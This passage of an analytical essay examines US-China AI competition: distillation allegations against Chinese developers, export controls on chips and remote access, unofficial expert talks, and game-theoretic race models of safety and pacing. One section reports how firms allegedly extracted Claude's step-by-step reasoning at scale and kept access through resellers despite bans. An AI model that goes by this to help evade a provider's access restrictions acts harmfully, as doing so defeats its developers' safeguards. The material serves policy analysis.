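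Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and request patterns. Some prompts asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step. Such answers are useful for training another model, and ordinary customers rarely request so many. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within a day. This evidence is specific, and the timing is hard to explain as normal use. But only Anthropic has the full records, so outsiders must rely heavily on its word, and it has long argued for tighter controls on China.

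If each answer had 1,000 tokens, 16 million answers from Claude would contain 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many. Nobody could build a frontier model from Claude's answers alone. They would be much more useful later in training, when a developer teaches a model that already has broad knowledge to do things like write code or plan a task, for which good examples are scarce.

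DeepSeek had responded to the earlier suspicions in a September 2025 paper in *Nature*. The company said it had not deliberately trained R1's base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible, since people often post such answers online, but it doesn't address what Anthropic later alleged about Claude. Others replied that American developers were in a poor position to complain because they had trained their own models on other people's writing. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. That reply weakens the moral complaint but doesn't settle whether the copying took place.

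By September 2026 the White House had taken up several companies' complaint about their customers. According to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, the Trump administration accused Chinese AI companies of stealing intellectual property through distillation and threatened sanctions. Beijing accused Washington of following a "Cold War playbook" to hold Chinese AI back.

American developers have restricted Chinese users' access to their services. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and refused to serve any company, wherever it was based, that was more than half owned by companies from countries Anthropic does not support, including China. A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore lost access under this rule, even though Singapore is a supported country. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies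 to share data with the intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude to develop competing models.

With this rule, a private company divided the blocs by ownership, more strictly than American law required. The rule has not worked very well. Anthropic, in describing the 24,000 accounts, says that resellers buy access to Claude and sell it on, so a Chinese developer can still use the model by paying one of them. Chinese developers may also have less need to distil American models as their own improve. But if distillation is as important as Anthropic believes, American progress speeds up Chinese progress, and an analyst cannot treat the two countries' capabilities as separate totals.

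Alibaba released Qwen openly for anyone to download, so Meta was entitled to use it. Anthropic, by contrast, forbids competitors to distil Claude by training on its answers, and can close an account when it detects this. In both cases, the recipient keeps the knowledge it has gained.

### Unofficial talks between experts

Some people cross the border for informal meetings about risk. Diplomats call such meetings *Track Two*, and official talks Track One. Think tanks and universities usually organise Track Two meetings, and retired officials, officers and academics attend in a private capacity. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit, runs several. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, attended several discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 and found a sense of "shared vulnerability".

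The clearest success of the unofficial talks on military AI concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use them. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who had taken part in the talks, told KPBS that this was only possible because of "years of quiet dialogue". As a participant, he may overstate the talks' importance, and the two governments might have reached such a modest agreement without them. But the experts had at least worked out a statement that neither side found threatening before any official had to propose it.

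Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, gave another example. After Beijing cut off military talks in 2022, American officials used unofficial meetings to suggest how the talks might resume, then negotiated the details through formal channels. The experts at these meetings carried messages for their governments, which fits a bloc model well.

Participants in these unofficial talks can't impose what they agree on, so their influence depends on whether anyone in government listens. Some participants say that the Trump administration takes less interest than its predecessors did. Scott Kennedy of CSIS thinks the talks can buy time and prepare the ground, but can't replace official leadership. The American participants worry about cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, while the Chinese participants give more weight to political stability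 and self-reliance in chips. At the Xiangshan Forum in Beijing in September 2026, security experts from both countries called for limits on AI in military systems, including nuclear ones, according to The Standard's *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference*.

### Dependence as a source of leverage

The writer Justin Sherman has argued, according to HSToday's summary of his essay, that talk of an AI "arms race" ignores the connections between the two countries' AI sectors. He is right about the connections, but two countries can depend on each other and still be opponents. In 1941 Japan bought most of its oil from the United States. That dependence made the American embargo that summer effective, and it also gave Japan a reason to go to war.

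Chips and minerals work in much the same way today. The American government restricts advanced chips, on which Chinese developers still depend, and China has answered by restricting critical minerals and rare earths that Western manufacturers need, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes. An analyst can represent this perfectly well with two players who each hold something the other wants. Whether the other ties in AI can serve as leverage depends on who is able to cut them:

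| Tie | Main direction | Trend | Who could cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | Both ways | Share falling | Either government, or nervous institutions |
| Researchers | China to US, with some returning | Fewer newcomers, settled people staying | Washington through visas, Beijing through travel approvals |
| Open-weight models | Both ways, now increasingly China to US | Use growing | Nobody for published models, Beijing for future ones |
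| Distillation | US to China | Unclear | American developers, in part |
| Chips | US to China | Changes with policy | Either government |

Threatening to expel Chinese researchers would give the United States little leverage over China, because carrying out the threat would hurt the United States more. If it expelled everyone whose first degree is from a Chinese university, American institutions would lose about a third of their leading AI authors, and China would gain many of them. Something similar happened on a small scale in 1955, when the United States deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen after accusing him of communist sympathies. He went on to lead China's missile programme.

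The table also shows why the fourth condition gets a mixed result. Ties among researchers are weakening, and chips reach Chinese developers only when both governments allow it, so a bloc model that includes trade and threats can represent both. It is less able to represent the spread of AI models and ideas, which cross the border without either government's permission and cannot be recalled.

Beijing's draft export rules of October 2026 could eventually give it some leverage over Americans who use Chinese models. If officials stopped Moonshot from publishing its next Kimi model, an American start-up could keep using the one it had already downloaded. It would miss the improvements in the new one, but could look for a replacement from Meta, OpenAI or any other developer that still published models.

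## How the grouping of players changes a race model

To build a formal model of an AI race, a modeller first lists the players, then gives each one choices and payoffs and looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, uses two primary players, the United States and China. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also assumes two players, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may take part in the real race. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two separate races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers.

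The same technology and payoffs can lead to a race under one grouping of players and to restraint under another. Two-player games are still a good place to start, because they are easier to solve.

### A race with any number of teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Because n is not fixed, the model can represent either two blocs or many companies. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

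A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it receives 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The team wins one time in n, and a disaster is then more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop lowering their safety levels when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(n × e). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(n × e), or zero if μ is at least n × e.

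The number of teams and their enmity matter only through their product, so doubling either has the same effect. With μ at 1, the formula gives these results:

| Players | Enmity | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two blocs | 1 | 50% |
| Four companies | 1 | 75% |
| Four companies | 0.5 | 50% |
| Four companies | 0.25 | 0% |

A bloc model sets both the number of players and the enmity between them. Having only two players lowers the risk. But the model usually assumes high enmity, which raises the risk, because hostility between the two states is a main reason for using a bloc model. Two bitterly hostile blocs are exactly as dangerous as four companies that care half as much about who wins. Whether the bloc model overstates or understates the danger therefore depends on how much companies care about who wins.

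Real companies may feel differently about losing to a compatriot and losing to a foreigner. Armstrong and colleagues give every pair of teams the same enmity, but the calculation also works with the average of a team's enmities. If each of four companies has an enmity of 1 towards its two foreign rivals and 0 towards its compatriot, the average is two-thirds and the probability of disaster is 62.5 percent. This is still higher than for two blocs, because each company expects to win only a quarter of the time and so gives less weight than a bloc would to the accident it might cause.

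Having fewer teams can reduce the danger or increase it. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams cut their precautions most, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be a weak one. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 3, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 8 percent to 17 percent. When μ is 6, so that skill counts for more than cutting corners, the same change lowers the risk from 2.1 percent to 0.5 percent.

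### Two blocs or four companies

An even simpler example changes only the grouping. There are four companies, two American and two Chinese, and each can race or pause. A company that races gains b but makes an accident more likely, which lowers every company's payoff by 1, including its own. A company acting alone considers only its own payoff, so it races if b is above 1, whatever the others do. If all four race, each ends up with b − 4, which is a loss if b is below 4.

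If the two companies in each country form a bloc, the bloc's payoff is the sum of theirs. Each company that the bloc sets racing adds b to that sum and subtracts 2 from it, so the bloc races only if b is above 2.

| Gain from racing (b) | Separate companies | Two blocs | Best for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| 1.5 | Race | Pause | Pause |
| 3 | Race | Race | Pause |
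| 5 | Race | Race | Race |

At b = 1.5, the separate companies all race and each loses 2.5, while the blocs pause and lose nothing. For the other values of b in the table, both groupings give the same prediction.

So far, the blocs have had no wish to beat each other. To add this rivalry, suppose that a bloc gains e for each racing company it has beyond the other bloc's total, and loses e for each one it has below that total. At b = 1.5, a bloc now gains 1.5 + e and still loses 2 for each company it sets racing, so it races once e is above 0.5. If both blocs race, neither is ahead, so e adds nothing and each company loses 2.5, as it did when the companies acted separately.

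Joining companies into a bloc therefore makes them more careful only if the bloc's rivalry with the other country is weak enough. Writers who use a bloc model often assume that this rivalry is strong. The American government's approval of chip sales to China suggests that e, the strength of the rivalry, is not overwhelmingly large in Washington, at least for now.

One country could also be a bloc while the other is not. This may be the realistic case, since Beijing could probably order a pause more easily than Washington. At b = 1.5 and with no bonus for leading, the Chinese bloc pauses while the two American companies race. Each American company loses 0.5 and each Chinese company loses 2. If the Chinese companies raced too, each would lose 2.5, so the bloc keeps pausing. It would race only if it cared enough about the American lead.

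### Shared danger and the prize for being first

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) studies the same two forces in a more detailed model of developers in one country. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on research that makes its models more capable. Faster research leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. A catastrophe at one developer would destroy every developer's future profits, but each considers only its own loss. Arriving early also improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. A common rule that sets the same research share for everyone accounts for all the losses. It also removes the reward for speed, because nobody gets ahead.

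Gan applies this to the period between AI that automates the engineering side of AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

| Developers | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Any number, under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

These results are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three racing developers would spend half their compute on capability research. The direction of the results is more informative than their size, but the direction also depends partly on Gan's assumption that the total danger at a given pace stays the same however many developers share it. If each additional developer adds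 its own danger, developers may slow down as their number grows, though the total risk still rose in the cases he calculated.

The prize accounts for more of the racing than developers' disregard for each other's losses. Without the prize contest, the three developers' risk falls from 75 to 12 percent. If the contest remains but each developer bears the full danger it creates, the risk falls only to 33 percent. In a bloc model, a government could therefore slow its own developers a great deal by imposing a common rule. But if the government believes the first country will win a similar prize, the contest returns at the national level.

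Developers could also slow down without a government. Gan considers the case where all of them publish their capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would add to a danger they all shared in full, so they would choose the same pace as under a common rule. Chinese developers who publish their models come closer to this than American ones who do not. Their releases still fall short of the ideal, as Gan notes, because they publish finished models, often after months of private work, and foreign competitors can use them too.

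Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off, much like the companies in the four-company example when b is between 1 and 4. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. On this account, an analyst who treats several competing companies as one player will overestimate their caution.

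### When two rivals can slow down

In the models above, each player chooses its pace or its safety level once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms watch each other and adjust their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than racing, and determines the *safety threshold*, the level of capability that people know how to handle. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

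A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate of α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate, β. If both firms advance together, profits grow at α − β. A firm that races instead of keeping to the safety threshold gains an extra 1 − g of capability per unit of time. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to profit growth if both firms race rather than neither, and (1 − g)α if the rival's capability is the same whether or not the firm races.

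Fudenberg and Koh compare these two rates with the *effective hazard*. This is the constant level of danger that would make a race starting at the threshold exactly as unattractive as the real one, in which the danger may grow. The comparison gives three regions, shown here with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5:

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | The firms race, and lasting joint pacing from a tie is impossible |
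| Between the two rates | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing are possible |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is possible, but racing in all circumstances is not |

A firm can do better by racing forever than by pacing when the danger is low, so any promise to pace would fail. When the danger is high, a firm gains by spending some time at a safe level, even if its rival never slows down.

In the middle region, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can achieve this alone. In one example, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival keeps racing afterwards, the leader's payoff is 0.340 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start. If both would pace after the rival caught up, slowing down would be the better choice. The outcome therefore depends on what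 each firm expects of the other. A firm does best to pace if it expects its rival to pace too, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* also rejects that description of the AI race.

Developers can keep a new model to themselves for months, so Fudenberg and Koh also examine what happens when each firm sees the other's progress only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly starts racing then builds up a lead before its rival can respond, and the rival cannot close the gap by racing at the same speed. In the middle region, firms keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above (a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9), Fudenberg and Koh's formula limits the lag to 0.61 of the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is only 0.09.

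Letting firms see each other's internal progress therefore makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because each firm can check that its rival is doing what it promised. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that disaster is least likely when nobody knows any team's capability. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to take more risks.

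### From two firms to two countries

Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. For the results to apply, the two countries would have to resemble the model's two firms in several ways.

A two-bloc model assumes that each country chooses its speed as a single player. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other American developers each choose their own speed, and the national frontier moves whenever one of them improves on the best model. If three developers slowed down and a fourth raced, Chinese officials would see the same progress as if the American government had decided to race. In the model, they would respond by racing, even though the American government might have wanted to slow down.

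Countries would also need payoffs similar to those of firms. If they were such strong rivals that only their relative position mattered to them, β would be almost as large as α, and they would gain almost nothing if both raced. With a constant hazard above the threshold, pacing would then be possible even when the danger was very small. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, more enmity always increases risk. Two hostile countries could still end up racing, however, because β does not change the upper limit of the middle region.

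Governments may have more reason than firms to avoid a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms in their model, which care only about their lost profits, also counted the losses to society. A government presumably counts some of those losses, at least for its own citizens. But a government that expects an accident to hurt mainly the other country would have less reason to slow down than either firm in the model.

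The most difficult requirement for Washington is that the United States would have to let its lead disappear. In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind always races, and the leader eventually waits for it to catch up unless the frontier is too far above the safety threshold. The two firms advance together only after the one behind has caught up. Amodei, by contrast, wants American companies to slow down only as far as their lead allows.

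The model also assumes that both firms can race at the same top speed and that neither learns from the other. In fact, the United States has far more compute than China, and capabilities spread between the countries through distillation and open-weight models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes this spread in a model of two countries. The follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less left to copy. The leader can therefore pause for longer than its lead in months suggests, but it can do this only once.

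Gan also calculates that a monthly limit on risk reduces the probability that the leader causes a catastrophe but increases the global probability of one. The limit slows the leader most when its AI is already very capable, and a racing follower can then draw level at that dangerous stage.

Finally, each government would need to learn about the other country's internal models soon enough to respond. Some American developers have promised to give independent evaluators access, but these evaluators do not report to the Chinese government, and the US government has no comparable access to DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models. Fudenberg and Koh's results fit two closely matched American developers better than the two countries today. They would fit the countries better if both governments controlled the pace of AI development at home and allowed inspections.

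### Role-playing games

Players in a role-playing game can change sides, unlike those in a formal model, so researchers can see which groups form. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 role-play events, each with three to 70 participants. One version has eight roles: the presidents and defence chiefs of both countries, and the chief executives and AI laboratory heads of Tencent and Alphabet, Google's parent company. The paper cites experiments in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than experts who only tried to imagine the other side's position.

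The game developed into Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024. The basic design has two government teams and two company teams. In each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions and assigns its researchers to projects, either openly or in secret. A facilitator decides what happens next, sometimes by rolling dice.

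Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw three kinds of race. Companies raced only against each other when governments left them alone. In most games, states competed through their companies by funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships. In a large minority of games, the states raced directly, which often required them to take over companies.

The four teams usually formed two national blocs, and the American bloc was less united. Players representing the Chinese government and a Chinese company often sat at the same table and planned their moves together, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. The American government team spent its early turns persuading companies to join it. American companies generally sided with their government, but they acted behind its back much more often than Chinese companies did.

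In few games did the blocs agree to slow down or develop AI jointly. When they did, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. When a team was ready to deploy the most advanced AI in the game, the facilitator almost always offered it the chance to wait for safety reasons, but no team accepted.

Some of these results come from the design of the game. Its basic version has only two company teams, which leaves less room for competition between companies from the same country than the real industry does, although some games did turn into a race between two American companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that China nationalised companies more easily than the United States did. But facilitators made the American team pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or the courts, so this result partly reflects what the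 facilitators already believed.

The players were also unrepresentative of officials and executives. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, and eight were entirely online. In most games, many players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and would have known the usual account of a two-country race. The three facilitators helped design the game and summarised their own impressions, and only 17 games had written records. The study is better evidence of how Western AI specialists expect governments and companies to behave than of how those governments and companies would behave.

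*GPS-Bench* (2026) replaces the human players with AI agents. In a case study on chip controls, agents representing governments, chipmakers and AI developers formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese members. When the instructions required each agent to include a partner from the rival side, 37 of 72 coalitions had members from both countries. The language models behind the agents were trained on the same commentary that people read, so the first result may simply reproduce it. The second result suggests that the coalitions depend heavily on the instructions.

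### Whether two players cooperate more easily than many

Some people would prefer governments to take over AI development because they think two states could sign a treaty but a dozen companies would never agree to one. In a small group, each player knows whom to negotiate with, can notice when somebody cheats and can threaten to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan cites the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane for the view that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have a large shared stake. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which models a race among any number of developers, concludes more narrowly that a small number helps them find partners and observe violations, but that each deal still takes considerable resources to make and verify.

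The four-company example can show the effect of the number of players alone. Suppose the companies make the same choice repeatedly, with b at 1.5, and all promise to pause until any company races, then race forever. A company that breaks the promise gains 0.5 in the first round and loses 2.5 in every later one. It will keep the promise if a payoff in the next round is worth at least one-sixth as much to it as the same payoff now. This threshold is one-half for two companies and one-eighteenth for ten. Cooperation is easier with more companies in this example because the race they are trying to avoid would do more damage.

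Two blocs with no wish to beat each other would pause at b = 1.5 without any agreement, so it is their rivalry that tempts them to cheat. If e is 1, a bloc that cheats gains 0.5 per company in the first round and loses 2.5 per company in each later round, the same as a separate company. To keep cooperating, it must therefore value the next round at least one-sixth as much as the present one. If e is 3, the minimum rises to one-half. In this example, two blocs cooperate more easily than four companies if e is below 1, and less easily if it is above 1.

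This assumes that everyone notices cheating after one round. If detection takes four rounds, each of the four companies has to value the next round at 64 percent of the present one, instead of 17 percent. Detection time can therefore matter more than the number of players. Many companies are harder to watch than a few, but two governments with secret military programmes may be harder still.

Companies in one country also share a government that could enforce a common rule, which two rival states lack. States have other advantages, including spies, satellites and long experience of treaties, and antitrust law does not stop them from agreeing to limit output. Past agreements do not clearly show that small groups cooperate more easily. Gan notes that arms control agreements are rare, even though the United States and the Soviet Union reached some, while nearly every country joined the Montreal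 Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Those countries could check each other's compliance without exposing military secrets.

In Gan's model, an agreement between only two players may still fail. Both countries pause capability research while their stocks of chips keep growing. The longer the pause lasts, the sooner a country that secretly resumes work can overtake the paused frontier, and the less time the other has to respond. The follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. Detecting cheating in time becomes more expensive, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

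In Gan's main example, the two countries can sustain the pause for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start. These durations depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, but the example shows that the cost of monitoring can make an agreement unworkable even between two players.

The problem gets worse as the countries become more equal. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from cheating would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. China's growing supply of chips could therefore make an agreement harder to keep, although it might also make Beijing more willing to negotiate as an equal.

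The comparison between two states and many companies also counts only the negotiators, although others can make an agreement fail, as in Putnam's two-level games. If two governments agree to pause training at four companies, all four still have to stop. If both governments can direct their companies, there are only two players. Otherwise, the treaty depends on all six, and inspectors have to watch each company as closely as if it had signed the treaty itself.

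## What the bloc assumption does to strategy

Strategic advice changes depending on who the players are. For example, a treaty that needs six parties to comply is harder to keep than one that needs two. Most of this advice rests on a short argument with a step that treats a country as a single actor. If that step is wrong, the advice sometimes fails too, but it may also hold in a weaker form or apply to a different actor.

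### "If we slow down, China wins"

The usual argument against slowing down has four steps:

1. American developers are some months ahead of Chinese ones.
2. If we slow down, that lead shrinks.
3. If the lead disappears, a Chinese developer will reach the decisive capabilities first.
4. The Communist Party would then control those capabilities, which would be worse than the accidents a slower pace might prevent.

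Step 2 depends on treating the United States as one bloc, because "we" can mean a company or a country. Suppose Anthropic has the best model in the world, with OpenAI one month behind, Google two months and the best Chinese developer six. Anthropic stops for three months while the others continue at the same speed. OpenAI catches up after one month and from then on has the best American model. The American lead over China falls from six months to five, while Anthropic loses three months and drops to third place. If all three American companies stop for three months, the American lead falls to three months.

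One company's pause therefore delays the country by no more than the gap between its best developer and the next. An executive who says China would win if his company paused is mostly describing a loss to American competitors. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run by six weeks set the United States back six weeks at most, and probably much less. The exception is a leader so far ahead that no other company in the country could soon replace it, which might happen if one company automated its own research first.

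The step is much stronger when the proposal is a law, because a law slows every large American developer at once. The dispute is then about how much it slows them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the rules then under discussion, such as California's SB 53. They would make the largest developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks. Two non-profits that run similar tests have budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million a year, so Alexander assumed a company would spend $25 million on testing, a thousandth of the $25 billion or more he expected GPT-6 to cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delays would raise the figure to about 1 percent, and he added another 1 percent for the next round of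 rules. At that total of 2 percent, an American compute advantage of 10 to 1 would fall to about 9.8 to 1.

Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, losing 2 percent of compute shortens the lead by three to six days. Even if the rules used up ten times as much compute as he thinks, the lead would shrink by only one to two months.

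The estimate does not cover rules that impose a delay directly. Amodei's suggestion that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one could use up between a fifth and three-quarters of a lead of four to nine months. The real loss would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models, but it would still be significant. Alexander also concedes that some rules could do more harm than their cost suggests. His example is a Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess AI decisions for discrimination. Such rules could slow the spread of AI through the economy, which is where he thinks China is most likely to win.

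Officials in the Trump administration put more weight on speed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). David Sacks opposed safety rules for a similar reason but also questioned whether selling chips abroad was bad for the United States. Alexander finds these views hard to combine. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without chip smuggling and ten times as much with it. Allowing sales of the chips then under discussion would have cut the ratio to about two. Someone who worries about losing 2 percent of the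 lead to safety rules should worry far more about losing most of it through Nvidia's chip sales.

One defence of the sales is that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Alexander thinks this has never worked, because China always builds its own version. The results of the H200 policy have since given both sides some support. Chinese officials restricted purchases to protect domestic chipmakers, and Bessent himself complained of "a paucity of orders", so the sales created little dependence. For the same reason, they reduced the American lead much less than the projections implied.

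Supporting both chip sales and light AI regulation is puzzling only if both policies are supposed to serve a single national lead. Nvidia gains from chip sales and AI developers gain from light regulation, so an administration that listens to both can end up with both policies. This does not prove that lobbying explains Sacks's position.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on how unified China is. Alexander writes that the Chinese "don't really believe" in superintelligence, but makes a footnoted exception for Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek. This exception matters because Liang runs one of the few Chinese companies that could build superintelligence first. If one of them did, step 4 would probably hold, since officials can demand a finished model far more easily than they can direct its development. Division within China therefore does little to weaken step 4, and the best reply to "China wins" is usually to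 ask which Americans would be slowing down.

Rules that slow American AI development might not help China on balance. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that secure data centres keep Chinese spies out as well as dangerous models in, and that chips which report their location would make smuggling harder. He also hopes that American caution would strengthen the Chinese officials and researchers who want more attention to safety, which makes sense only if people in China disagree about how much attention it should get.

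### Chip controls and who pays for them

The case for export controls is that advanced chips largely determine how good a developer's models can be, and the American government can keep those chips out of Chinese hands. Weaker Chinese developers would mean a weaker China, so the controls would preserve the American lead. This argument depends on treating each country as a unified bloc, both in moving from weaker developers to a weaker China and in assuming that a chip withheld from China benefits "America".

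For years the controls had a large gap. A company headquartered in China that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them elsewhere. As chip sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the leading importers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule meant to close the gap, and it took effect three days later.

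Part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers rented computing power. It requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore also counts. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing a calculation by TechCrunch. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 Nvidia chips of similar speed. With 750 it would have needed about five months, and newer models need far more compute.

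The other part concerns five countries where Commerce sees a high risk of smuggling: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Anyone shipping advanced chips there now needs a licence, unless the company receiving them or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Microsoft could therefore receive chips without a licence at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, while the supplier to an identical Malaysian-owned data centre on the same street would have to apply for one. Law firms disagree about who must report the exempt shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the exporter must, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the American recipients must report monthly.

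This exemption makes the bloc model part of the law, at least for deciding which companies Washington trusts. The law's American bloc is also narrower than the American alliance. Chip designers need "authorized" status to avoid extra licensing, and according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), those headquartered in Israel cannot qualify.

The effects look quite different when one follows them to particular organisations:

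| Organisation | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba | Lose large rented clusters abroad unless a licence comes through |
| Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers | Gain customers who have fewer alternatives |
| American cloud companies | Can expand in the five countries more easily than local competitors, but lose large Chinese customers |
| Malaysian and Singaporean data-centre companies | Need licences for new chips and may lose their main customers |
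| Nvidia | Loses some sales, or sells the same chips to Americans |
| American AI developers | Face weaker Chinese rivals and perhaps less competition for chips |

The rule treats even a single Chinese company differently depending on how it uses the chips. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks videos for TikTok's users. ByteDance can therefore rent large numbers of chips to recommend videos but needs a licence to train a large language model on them. An inspector would have trouble telling which task the chips were running at a given time.

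The argument for export controls holds up fairly well even if China is divided. If the aim is to hold back the best Chinese model, it makes no difference whether Moonshot or Alibaba builds it, because both need chips. Washington also only has to withhold licences, which governments can do well, and doesn't have to persuade anyone to train a model. The argument is less convincing if the aim is to weaken China over ten or 20 years. Beijing was already telling its developers to avoid Nvidia, so American officials have partly enforced a policy that Chinese industrial planners wanted. Bessent thinks that China's own chips are "many years behind". If he is wrong, Huawei may turn out to have gained more from the controls than Chinese developers lost.

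The rule also shows that the United States is not a settled, unified actor. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the rule and wrote it. Departments rarely disclose that someone else wrote their rules, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this statement as a sign that the agencies were split over whether to issue the rule. WilmerHale adds that Commerce had previously told companies that export rules did not cover selling computing power as a service. According to the National Law Review, the department now claims that renting to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023. A Malaysian operator who believed the earlier advice has 90 days to get a licence or risk losing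 future supplies.

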